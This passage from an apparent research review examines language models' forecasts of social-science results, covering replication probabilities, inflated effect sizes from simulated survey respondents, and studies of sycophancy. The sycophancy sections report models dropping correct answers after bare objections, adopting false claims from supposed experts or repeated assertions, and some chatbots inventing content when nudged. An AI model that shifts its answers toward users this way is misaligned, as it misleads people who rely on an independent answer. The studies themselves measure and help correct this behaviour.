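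DeepSeek did worse than the average-rate forecast, with a Brier score of 0.223, because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Adjusting its answers with a formula fitted to known outcomes improved its score to 0.148. A model's answers can therefore contain useful information about an outcome even when its stated probabilities are very poorly calibrated.

Predicting whether a trial will be completed differs from predicting whether the treatment works, and both differ from predicting whether a social science result will replicate. These forecasts are also weak evidence of how a model would handle a finding for which it can't recall any later evidence. The Center for Open Science is building benchmarks that will compare language models' judgements about research with people's, including on replication. Until such results exist, the case for trusting a chatbot's replication forecasts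 rests on analogy with other kinds of forecasts.

### How much confidence an unfamiliar finding deserves

Given only that a finding is a positive, quantitative result from a prominent journal, a model should estimate about a 50% chance that a replication would find a significant effect in the original direction. The original p-value justifies adjusting that estimate.

| What the model knows | Defensible chance of replicating | Basis |
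|---|---|---|
| A positive finding in a prominent journal | About 50% | SCORE; Gordon and colleagues |
| The p-value is 0.005 or less | About 70% to 75% | Gordon and colleagues |
| The p-value is above 0.005 | About 30% | Gordon and colleagues |
| The p-value is 0.05 and the replication is no larger than the original | 10% to 25% | Vu and Faridani |
| The p-value is below about 0.00005 and the replication is no larger than the original | At least 80% | Vu and Faridani |

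If the two rates from Gordon and colleagues had been known in advance and used as forecasts, they would have had a Brier score of about 0.20 on those 103 findings, better than the markets and roughly at the Center for Open Science's target. But rates chosen after the fact usually look better than they would on new findings. Most of these figures also come from experiments, and every team's failure in round 1 shows that patterns from older projects can transfer poorly.

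Replication rates may differ for observational research. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 43% to 50% chance of replicating in economics studies that use natural experiments instead of random assignment, compared with 34% in randomised trials in economics. They attribute most of the difference to sample size, but they could not check these estimates against actual replications.

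For most unfamiliar findings, a model can justifiably give a probability between 30% and 75%. The challenge supports a similar range. In rounds 2 and 3, only 61% to 78% of claims with scores in the top fifth replicated, compared with about 30% of those in the bottom fifth. A much higher or lower probability usually requires evidence from outside the original paper, such as a successful replication or a large preregistered study.

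One of the sample claims from round 1 comes from a study which found that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time, with a p-value of 0.006. Vu and Faridani estimate that a psychology finding with a p-value of 0.005 has a 44% chance of replicating if the replication is the same size as the original. Replicators typically use larger samples, which raise the chance by about a third, to nearly 60%. A model could defensibly tell a user that the finding has roughly an even chance of holding up, but without other evidence it would not be justified in saying that research shows the link is real.

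## Do models overestimate how large effects are?

In the largest test of language models' effect-size forecasts, GPT-4 ranked effects well but predicted them to be about twice as large as they were. Size is important because a finding can replicate and still be too small to matter. Someone choosing between two campaign messages, for example, needs to know how many points each one moves opinion, and a model can rank the messages correctly while getting both numbers wrong.

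### Forecasts from simulated respondents

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, built an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American and the message from one condition of an experiment, then asked how that person would answer the survey question. They repeated this for a whole simulated sample in each condition, rather than asking GPT-4 directly how large each effect was.

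The predicted effect is the average simulated answer with the treatment minus the average without it. If simulated people rate a policy at 58 out of 100 on average after reading a message and at 50 otherwise, the predicted effect is 8 points.

These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the released data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original experimenters had stated hypotheses. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

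In case GPT-4 had memorized some results, the researchers separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted when its training data ended. The correlation stayed high for these studies, at 0.90 in the 2024 version. Forecasts from well-known open-weight models also correlated highly with the results.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses. In a commentary on the paper, the economist Bickley notes that combining the two kinds of forecast worked better than using either alone. Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

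The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome. Pooled expert forecasts did no better than the model, which suggests the task is harder. One likely reason is that interventions aimed at the same outcome often have similar effects, so sampling error accounts for more of the differences between their results. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, even perfect forecasts of the true effects would correlate with the estimates at about 0.71.

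Ashokkumar and colleagues also assessed whether the forecasts could help identify effects that need replication. A forecast made without the original result can help check it, but the check is less reliable if the model exaggerates effects. Suppose the true effect is 2 points, a small study reports 4 because of the winner's curse, and the model predicts 4 because it doubles every effect. The two estimates match even though both are twice the true effect. Researchers would need to rescale forecasts before using them to check the size of a published effect.

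### Why the ranking can be right when the sizes are wrong

Correlation measures whether forecasts and results rise and fall together. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the correlation can't show that all the forecasts are too large. In the table, a model predicts effects of 10, 4 and 2 points for three messages whose true effects are 5, 2 and 1.

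| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 5 | 2 | 1 | |
| Model's forecast | 10 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Zero for every message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Model's forecast, halved | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each forecast is twice the true effect, so the forecasts correlate perfectly with the true effects. But their squared error is no lower than if the model had forecast zero for every message, because both forecasts miss by the full size of the effect. The model's forecasts are still useful, since halving them removes the error entirely. Likewise, the overconfident model's probabilities in the first section became useful once a reader learned to relabel them.

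In practice, researchers estimate the multiplier from past experiments by fitting a regression line that predicts real effects from forecasts. If the line passes through zero, its slope is

slope = sum of (forecast × true effect) / sum of (forecast²)

For the three messages, this is (50 + 8 + 2) / (100 + 16 + 4), or 0.5. A forecast of 6 points for a new message would then become 3.

Real forecasts also contain errors that vary from one experiment to the next, and these affect the slope too. In a regression with an intercept, the slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the real effects, divided by the standard deviation of the forecasts. If the correlation were 0.8 and the standard deviations were equal, the slope would be 0.8 even if the forecasts were not too large on average. This is because unusually large forecasts are partly due to error, so the regression shrinks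 them.

Shao and colleagues tested the correction on the 156 comparisons. They fitted the slope on all studies but one, applied it to the remaining study, and repeated this for each study. They scored the forecasts by skill, the proportion by which forecasts reduce the average squared error compared with always predicting zero. Rescaling raised GPT-4's skill from 0.10 to 0.66.

Those two figures imply how far the forecasts overshot. If forecasts are k times the size that would fit the results best, then

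skill before rescaling = skill after rescaling × (1 − (k − 1)²)

With values of 0.10 and 0.66, k is about 1.9, which is consistent with Bickley's description of the forecasts as around twice the real results. If k were exactly 2, the uncorrected skill would be zero, as it is for the three messages.

It is less clear why simulated people overreact. Part of the reason in some studies is that simulated answers vary too little, as they did in the Many Labs 2 simulations. This inflates effects measured in standard deviations. A 2-point difference is 0.1 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 20 points, but 0.4 when it is 5. Shao and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the human answers, so low variation in the simulated answers can't explain the doubling in their figures.

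### When the correction doesn't carry over

A slope fitted on past experiments works only if the model exaggerates new effects by about as much as it exaggerated the old ones. The best evidence that the exaggeration may differ comes from Shao and colleagues' tests of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about climate norms. One experiment had 4,003 American participants, and the treatment was telling people that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. Shao and colleagues gave the simulated respondents the real participants' earlier answers.

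The message hardly changed people's intentions to speak up about climate change. In the first experiment, the effect was 0.007 standard deviations in people and 0.028 in the simulation. In the second, with 3,361 people in 11 countries, the effects were 0.031 and 0.040. The tests found no significant overestimation and ruled out overestimates larger than 0.08 standard deviations. These results are weak evidence about whether Sonnet estimates effect sizes accurately in general, because a forecast of zero would also have passed.

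The first message did have a large effect on people's beliefs about other Americans, raising an index of them by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet's simulated respondents moved by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Halving that forecast, a correction based on the GPT-4 results, would increase the error from 0.29 to 0.32. Shao and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. All five models that answered the questions also underestimated the effect.

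A slope can also fail to hold across outcomes and prompts. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions in 62 countries. The simulated answers were nearly as close to people's answers as the predictions of simple regressions trained on human data. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

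A model can predict people's answers accurately and still get the effect wrong, or the reverse, because an effect is the difference between two conditions. If simulated answers are 10 points too high in both conditions, the errors cancel and the effect is exactly right. If they are perfect in the control condition and 3 points too high in the treatment condition, the answers are much more accurate but the effect is off by 3 points.

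Errors were largest for behaviour, which the experiment measured with a task that earned participants real tree planting. Participants' belief in climate change barely predicted how much of the task they did (a correlation of 0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, so the model overstated the link between belief and behaviour. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one intervention and left it about the same for another. For a third, whose effect the model had been underestimating, it increased the error by 8 points.

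Changing the prompt made an even bigger difference. Showing the models real answers from similar participants brought the simulated answers closer to the human ones, but it raised Claude's average error on behavioural effects from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A slope fitted with one prompt would be useless with the other. Li and Ji tested only climate topics and lightweight models, so current leading models may make larger or smaller errors.

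Multiplying a forecast by a positive slope cannot correct a wrong sign. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o agents repeat three foreign-policy experiments in which people had deliberated as peers or advised a leader. The experiments tested whether people take more risks to avoid losses, whether deaths make an incident look deliberate, and whether a proposal seems worse when it comes from an adversary. The simulated and human effects had the same sign in five of six group comparisons. In the sixth, the model predicted a clear effect, while the human estimate was slightly in the opposite direction and not significant.

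Training on experimental data is another possible remedy. Socrates (2025) is a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. In studies absent from its training, its predicted distributions of answers were 26% closer to the human ones than its base model's, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. Given Li and Ji's results, though, this improvement in simulating answers may not make the predicted effects more accurate.

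### Asking the model directly

Most users ask a model directly how much a fact-check shifts opinion instead of running a simulation. The model's answer, whether a number or a word like "substantially", may draw on remembered abstracts and reviews, and it may not match the result the same model would produce by simulating a thousand respondents.

*Automated Social Science: Language Models as Scientist and Subjects* tested whether a model could predict the results of its own simulations. The model proposed causal hypotheses about situations such as auctions, and other instances of it then acted out those situations. It was good at predicting whether each effect would be positive or negative, but unreliable about the sizes. So a model may be unable to state a quantity that researchers could measure in its own simulations. Because the results were simulated, the test doesn't show how far the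 model's direct answers stray from human behaviour.

An early comparison with human results was much more favourable. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. But the effects all came from one study, and correlation doesn't measure whether the forecasts were the right size.

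*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. It was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The accuracy rate doesn't measure errors in effect size. Vivalt's forecasts of planned trials and the economics benchmark by Lee and colleagues, both described earlier, are also relevant to how models answer direct questions. A fuller test would check the 90% ranges models give for each effect.

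Users have no good reason to halve the number a chatbot gives until someone has fitted a slope to direct answers. The number may well be too large for a different reason, which is that the published estimates the chatbot was trained on are inflated. For example, halving the published average for nudges would still leave it about five times the estimate corrected for publication bias.

### Replacing people or supplementing them

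Critics of simulation object to more than the size of the effects. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as a Source of Human Behavioral Data*, call replacing participants with simulated ones "unreliable", though it sometimes comes close to human behaviour. Interactions, in which an effect depends on a second variable, are especially difficult to reproduce. A replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, summarised in *The AI interviewer*, recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", which imitate particular people, don't yet reproduce those people's views.

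High agreement rates can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues compared simulated and real people on whether those with certain traits responded more strongly to a treatment. The simulated and real results agreed in 91 of 108 cases, but in all 91 neither showed a significant difference, so the simulation reproduced none of the significant differences found in real people.

Many forecasts of average effects would also be close to the truth if the model had ignored the treatments. The reanalysis by Shao and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's unscaled forecasts were demonstrably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect, and 58 of 156 passed. A model that ignored the treatments but had the same amount of noise would be expected to pass 61 times. The evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the treatments comes from cases where a forecast of zero would have failed the test. GPT-4 passed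 in 16 of those cases, while the model that ignored the treatments would be expected to pass in fewer than two.

Van Loon and Kanopka's alternative is to keep the human participants and add the predictions to their data. One such method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an effect as

simulated effect for everyone + (human effect in the sample − simulated effect for the same sample)

Suppose the simulated effect is 8 points across a whole population. Among the people a researcher surveyed, the simulated effect is 9 points and the real one is 4. The combined estimate is 8 + (4 − 9), or 3 points. In the simulation, the sample is slightly more responsive than the population, so the method lowers the human estimate by a point. If the model doubles every effect, the estimate should drop by only half a point, which is why researchers often give the adjustment a smaller weight.

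Most of the accuracy comes from the human data. In the individual versions of the foreign-policy experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a quarter of the human answers and measured how far each estimate fell from the full human result. The average error was 0.086 with the human answers alone, 0.085 with an adjustment whose weight was estimated from the data, and 0.100 with the full adjustment. When they deliberately drew samples that overrepresented some kinds of people, the adjustment reduced the error in only 41% of draws.

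The gain is small because it depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.3 across people, the best possible weighting reduces the variance of the estimate by 9%, about as much as recruiting 10% more participants. GPT-4's correlation of 0.81 is across experiments, so it doesn't increase the gain.

That correlation is more useful before a study begins. A researcher with twenty candidate messages and the money to test five can use simulated effects to choose the five, because the choice depends on how the messages rank. Li and Ji recommend this kind of screening. They also suggest calibrating the simulated effects against results from similar experiments, where these exist.

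## Does a model's confidence shift when the user proposes the answer?

Models usually move toward an answer that the user proposes, but how far depends heavily on the model and the wording. The tests in earlier sections mostly kept the user's opinion out of the prompt, but real users often reveal theirs, for example by adding that fact-checks surely backfire. If that remark raises the model's estimate of the probability that fact-checks backfire, two people with different views can get different accounts of the same evidence.

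Some shift in confidence is justified when the user proposes an answer, because a person's opinion can be evidence. Sycophancy is a shift toward what the user believes or wants, beyond what the user's statement warrants as evidence. Measuring it therefore requires estimating how strong that evidence is, which most studies don't attempt.

### Four ways to propose an answer

| Situation | Example | What the user reveals |
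|---|---|---|
| Asserted belief | "I think fact-checks backfire. Do they?" | An opinion |
| Leading question | "Why do fact-checks backfire?" | An assumption that the claim is true |
| Suggested answer | "Do fact-checks work? Or is it that they backfire?" | An answer the user is considering |
| Pushback | "No, they backfire," after the model has said they don't | Disagreement with a reply the user has read |

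Pushback can be more informative than an opening opinion because the user has seen the model's reasons and still disagrees. A suggested answer usually carries less information because the user is asking a question rather than making a claim. A leading question doesn't naturally call for a probability, so a model fails by leaving the question's assumption uncorrected, as models often did in the earlier test on neuromyths. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a similar failure in which some chatbots, when users nudged them about films, invented references to Hitler and added accurate historical details to the imaginary scenes.

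Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models tended to adopt views the user stated, and did so more if they were larger or had more training on human feedback. Sharma and colleagues found the same tendency across commercial assistants in 2023. Tran (2026) points out in *Not One Belief* that such studies usually combined the user's stance with a specific answer, so their results don't show which of the two moved the model.

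### How much movement is right

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the shift. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often users assert claims of this kind when the claims are true, divided by how often they assert them when the claims are false. Suppose a model gives a claim 40%, or odds of 0.67, when asked neutrally. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the user's assertion should raise the odds to 1, or 50%. A model that rises to 80%, or odds of 4, has treated the assertion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.

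Taking logarithms of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. The correct shift is log 1.5, or about 0.41, whatever probability the model started from. The shift from 40% to 80% is log 6, or about 1.79. Percentage points are misleading because the same evidence changes the probability of an uncertain claim by many more points than that of a nearly settled one. Six-to-one evidence raises 40% to 80%, but it raises 1% only to about 6%.

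In the results described earlier, prediction markets predicted success about twice as often for findings that replicated as for findings that didn't. A market's prediction of success should therefore roughly double the odds that a finding will replicate. A model that raises its odds sixfold because of an anonymous user's remark is giving that remark three times the weight that the combined bets of a group of researchers deserve.

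The right ratio also depends on where the user's opinion came from. Someone who says that fact-checks backfire has probably seen the same news stories as those in the model's training data, and the neutral answer already reflects those. For a memorable falsehood, the ratio could be below one, and the model should then move slightly away from the user's view. A user who ran a large unpublished trial is a much better source, and the model should move a long way toward their view if it has reason to believe them.

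### Separating the user's influence from other opinions

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measure sycophancy without needing to know the right likelihood ratio. They asked models for the probability of an outcome in three versions of the same prompt. One contained no opinion, one said that a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and one said that the user believed it. The prompt says nothing about what either person knows, so the two opinions should carry about the same weight. Any extra movement toward the user is the sycophantic part:

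user effect = log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(third person) / (1 − p(third person))]

The questions were about how a partly finished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. A sensible answer to such questions is often uncertain, as it is for contested social science claims, although the questions are not about research.

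The table applies each model's average shift to a claim that it would otherwise give 40%.

| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 44% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 38% | 54% |
| Mistral (7B) | 46% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 39% | 68% |

GPT-4o mini and the 3B Llama model shifted toward the user's opinion by amounts only four points apart, so they would have looked similarly sycophantic in a test with only the neutral and user versions. The third-person version shows a difference between them. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's, while the Llama model moved slightly away from the third person's opinion and a long way toward the user's.

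The comparison may still understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues expected that mentioning only one outside opinion would hint at the user's own view. If it does, the middle column already includes some deference to the user. The comparison could also overstate sycophancy if real users know more about their own questions than strangers do.

The second measure tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The model states how likely the outcome is before some piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach after seeing the evidence. Adding the user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's typical error by 0.097 where the model had already overreacted to the evidence. Where it had underreacted, the opinion happened to push it in the right direction and reduced the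 error by 0.104.

This second measure's target probability reflects the evidence but not the user's opinion, so a model could score worse for adjusting its confidence by the right amount in response to a well-informed user. Both measures work without an answer key, so researchers could apply them to claims that nobody has tried to replicate.

### Suggestions and expert claims

Most other tests use questions with known answers and count how often models get them wrong. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) simulated students who mention a possible answer. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. Some prompts suggested no answer, while others opened with "Is it" followed by one option, or with a student wavering between two options. Mentioning the correct answer raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning wrong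 answers lowered it by as much. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by about 8 points between the best and worst prompt types.

Arvin also looked at GPT-4.1 nano's token probabilities. On the first question in the dataset, the model gave the wrong option C a probability of 21% with no suggestion and 99% when the student, who did not claim to know, asked whether the answer was C. The odds rose more than 300-fold. This is a single example from a small model, but it illustrates how far token probabilities can move on a weak cue.

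*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) applies much stronger pressure. It gave 22 models 1,302 exam questions, first neutrally and then with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct." GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. Its average confidence in the wrong answer rose by 69 points. GPT-4.1 gave the expert's wrong answer 10% of the time, and its confidence in that answer rose by 2 points. GPT-5 gave the wrong answer 4% of the time.

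Even these low rates overstate the expert's influence, because they include questions on which the model had already chosen the same wrong answer. GPT-5 matched the expert 47 times, but 35 of those matched its neutral answer too. It switched to the expert's answer on only 12 questions, or 0.9%. The corresponding figures are 3.8% for GPT-4.1, 7.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71% for GPT-4.

The expert in this test is always wrong, so a model that ignored every user would get a perfect score. Outside the test, a confident doctor is usually worth listening to on a medical question. The results are good evidence that newer models resist false claims on questions they can answer, but the test can't show whether those models give real expertise the weight it deserves.

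Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, avoid this problem by testing correct user beliefs as well as incorrect ones. They took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches and let three models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". With reasoning turned on, Qwen-Plus was right 61% of the time when the user gave no opinion, 71% when the user's belief was correct and 56% when it was incorrect.

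They then added an instruction: "Unless the proposition is factually true, do not accommodate the user's view." This nearly closed the gap. Qwen-Plus was now right 64% of the time when the user was right and 63% when the user was wrong. The model had more or less stopped using the user's opinion, which removed the benefit of correct beliefs along with the harm of incorrect ones.

The same instruction had a different drawback in Doubao, a ByteDance model. When reasoning was off and the user stated an incorrect belief, it reduced wrong answers from 22% to 12%, but it also reduced correct answers from 42% to 38% and raised "uncertain" answers from 36% to 50%. The anti-sycophancy prompt defined when to answer "uncertain", whereas the other prompts only listed it as an option, so the definition by itself may explain some of the increase. More uncertainty may be an improvement on contested claims,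 but a model that becomes more uncertain about everything gains no resolution.

### Pushback after the model has replied

Tran's October 2026 study separates the user's stance from the answer the user supplies. Models answered short factual questions and then received one of several follow-up messages. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 trivia questions. The model's first answer was right on 119 and wrong on 81.

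| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without giving another | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the correct one | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states another wrong one | 0 | 30 |

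Tran concludes that the supplied answer moves the model and the stance does not. That fits the corrections, which almost all occurred when the user supplied the correct answer. It fits the losses less well, since simply saying "I think that's wrong" cost the model 71 of its 119 right answers. A bare objection seems to dislodge an answer without directing the model to a better one. (Many of the losses after a correct suggestion are scoring errors, because the first answer was a looser version of the correct one.)

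If a bare answer in the prompt is enough to influence a small model, some of what other tests measure as sycophancy may be a tendency to repeat any answer that appears in the text, regardless of who believes it. The student's question in Arvin's test could influence models in the same way.

Confidence changed less predictably than the answers did. Qwen's stated confidence fell by 10 points when the user either asked again or agreed, by 15 when the user gave the correct answer, and by 17 when the user gave a wrong one. It seemed to depend more on receiving another message than on its content. Phi-4's stated confidence rose in all four cases.

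A calibration score can make such a change look like an improvement. Before the wrong suggestions, Qwen's average stated confidence was 28% and its accuracy was 59%. Afterwards, its confidence was 10% and its accuracy was 44%. The expected calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.38, although the model had become less accurate and its confidence was still far below its accuracy. On the same answers, the error based on token probabilities rose from 0.23 to 0.41.

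How a disagreement is presented to a model also matters. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected cases where two models gave different answers to a multiple-choice question. They then showed the first model the second model's answer, either as a user's rebuttal or next to its own answer with a request to judge between them. The table gives averages for eight models.

| How the other answer appears | Switches when first answer was right | Switches when first answer was wrong |
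|---|---|---|
| Side by side, for judgement | 31% | 56% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |
| The answer alone, with a formal request to assess it | 16% | 32% |

The last two messages convey the same information, but the models switched more than three times as often after the casual one. The two switching rates can't both be the right response to one user's opinion. The formal message also included an instruction to consider the earlier analysis, which may account for part of the difference.

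Side-by-side judging made models switch answers less often, but it only slightly improved their ability to distinguish good challenges from bad ones. The gap between the two columns is 25 points for judging, 21 for the full rebuttal, and 17 for "The answer should be C". The models' first answers were wrong about half the time by design, so even indiscriminate switching improved their accuracy. At the switching rates for "The answer should be C", deferring would start to reduce accuracy once a model's first answers were right more than about 55% of the time.

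A model can overreact to disagreement even when it does not come from a user. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and stated how often that model was right, so they could calculate how much Gemma's confidence should have changed in each case.

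Gemma's confidence in its first choice changed by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount when the adviser disagreed, and 1.1 times when the adviser agreed. For example, a model that is 75% confident should drop to 56% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 27%. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

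Those results come from prompts that hid Gemma's first answer. In an ordinary chat, the earlier answer stays visible. Seeing it raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points and cut how often it changed its answer from 33% to 13%. This roughly offset the overweighting of opposing advice, leaving Gemma's confidence in its first answer about 9 points too high after such advice. A finding that models overweight criticism therefore doesn't mean that they always yield too easily in conversation.

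Repetition is a simpler test, because saying the same thing fifty times adds almost no evidence to saying it once. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times to seven models, in a *Scientific Reports* experiment described by Hedrih (2026) in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the statements at the first prompt and 18 at the last, and sometimes switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same one. Each model gave 5,000 replies, and the share that affirmed a falsehood ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5.

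The researchers later showed models their own false replies in a new conversation. Kelley reports in *Study*, the University of Arizona's announcement, that four of the models corrected all their errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its errors, but it had made only four. The tested models are old and the statements were plainly false, so the low rates for most of the models are weak evidence of how models handle claims that a careful model should consider 40% likely to be true.

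### Contested claims are a harder case

None of these studies asked models about contested social science findings and scored the answers against replications, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The closest early work may be a University of Waterloo test of GPT-3, described by AIhub. It covered more than 1,200 statements, including controversies, and used four wordings, one of which began with "I think". GPT-3 is far too old for the results to be much evidence about current models. In Stuff (2026), a researcher who had pressed chatbots about films and novels wrote that the group was only starting to extend its method to scientific literature. One of the group's open questions was whether pressure works differently when the facts are uncertain.

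There is good reason to think it does. Suppose a model treats the user's proposal as evidence that multiplies the odds of an answer by six. An obvious falsehood would rise from 1% probability to about 6%, so the model would still reject it and a test that counts wrong answers would not detect the shift. A contested claim would rise from 40% to 80%. A model that rarely agrees with obvious falsehoods may therefore still shift substantially on contested claims, where users most need an independent answer.

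Results from Liu and colleagues support this concern. With reasoning turned on, Qwen-Plus answered "uncertain" to the neutral versions of some questions. When the user stated an incorrect belief, it switched to the user's wrong answer in 56% of those cases. The figure for Doubao was 40%. When the user stated a correct belief, the share of "uncertain" answers from Qwen-Plus also fell, from 9.5% to 3.4%. If models treat contested claims like these questions, a user who states a firm opinion in either direction would tend to get an answer without hedges.

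None of these studies included the leading models of late 2026. Newer models did better than older ones in the PARROT test, but Arvin found somewhat larger effects in GPT-4.1 than in the older GPT-4o, so newer models don't necessarily do better.

### A sound test

A direct test would put each claim to the model in three separate conversations. In the first, the user asks for the probability that a specified replication will find a significant effect in the original direction. The second uses the same words but adds that the user thinks it will, and the third adds instead that the user thinks it won't. Repeating each version several times would separate the effect of the user's opinion from random variation between replies.

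A study should first measure how far the log-odds shift from the neutral answer when the user believes the claim and when the user doubts it. Suppose a model assigns a claim a 40% probability when asked neutrally, 80% when the user believes it and 35% when the user doubts it. The user's belief has counted as six-to-one evidence for the claim, but the user's doubt as only about 1.2-to-one evidence against it. This model is both sycophantic and biased toward affirming the claim. If its confidence instead fell in both conditions, as Qwen's did after every kind of follow-up, agreement with the user would not be the cause.

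Two more versions of the prompt would help explain the shifts. One would attribute the opinion to a third person, as in BASIL, to separate deference to the user from a response to opinions in general. The other would mention the possible answer without saying that anyone endorses it, to measure how much of the shift comes from the model repeating an answer it has just read.

Each claim is tested with one simulated user who supports it and one who opposes it. Exactly one of them is right, so the user's opinion carries no information within the test. A simple average of the scores from the two conditions would therefore penalise any shift in the model's confidence, including one that would be appropriate with real users. Weighting the conditions by how often real users are right corrects this. The table shows the resulting Brier scores, measured against replication outcomes, for claims to which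 the model gives 50% when asked neutrally.

| Probability given to the user's side | Users right 50% of the time | Users right 60% of the time | Users right 86% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the user) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% (user's word counts 1.5 to one) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 86% (user's word counts six to one) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

If users are right 60% of the time, giving their opinions the correct weight improves the score by only 0.01, while treating them as six-to-one evidence worsens it by 0.06. Unless users are well informed, ignoring their opinions does very little harm to a model's score. Researchers could find out which column applies by asking ordinary chatbot users to predict replication results before they are public.

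The model also shouldn't be able to have memorised the outcomes of the claims. A model has good reason not to change its confidence in a result it remembers, so a test built on famous replications would make models look less influenced by the user's answer than they are on unfamiliar findings. Measuring shifts takes fewer claims than measuring calibration, because each claim serves as its own control. A hundred claims could give a fairly precise average shift even if they were too few to measure calibration well.

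Pushback needs a separate test, since a good model should sometimes change its answer a lot. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted 85% of valid corrections on difficult exam questions, compared with 99% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so a model can also resist users too much. After the model gives its probability, the user could reply with a bare objection, a flawed argument, or an accurate report of a large failed replication. The objection and the flawed argument should barely change the probability, while the failed replication should lower it sharply, and by about the same amount whether or not the user seems pleased with the result.

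## Why does training leave models overconfident, and can training correct it?

Developers usually reward a model for answers that people like or that match an answer key, and neither reward depends on whether the model's confidence was justified. Also rewarding calibration helps a lot. In one well-documented experiment, it removed most of the calibration error on the subject used for training and about half of it on other subjects. For social science, the main obstacle is having too few known outcomes to train on.

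### Models and people compared

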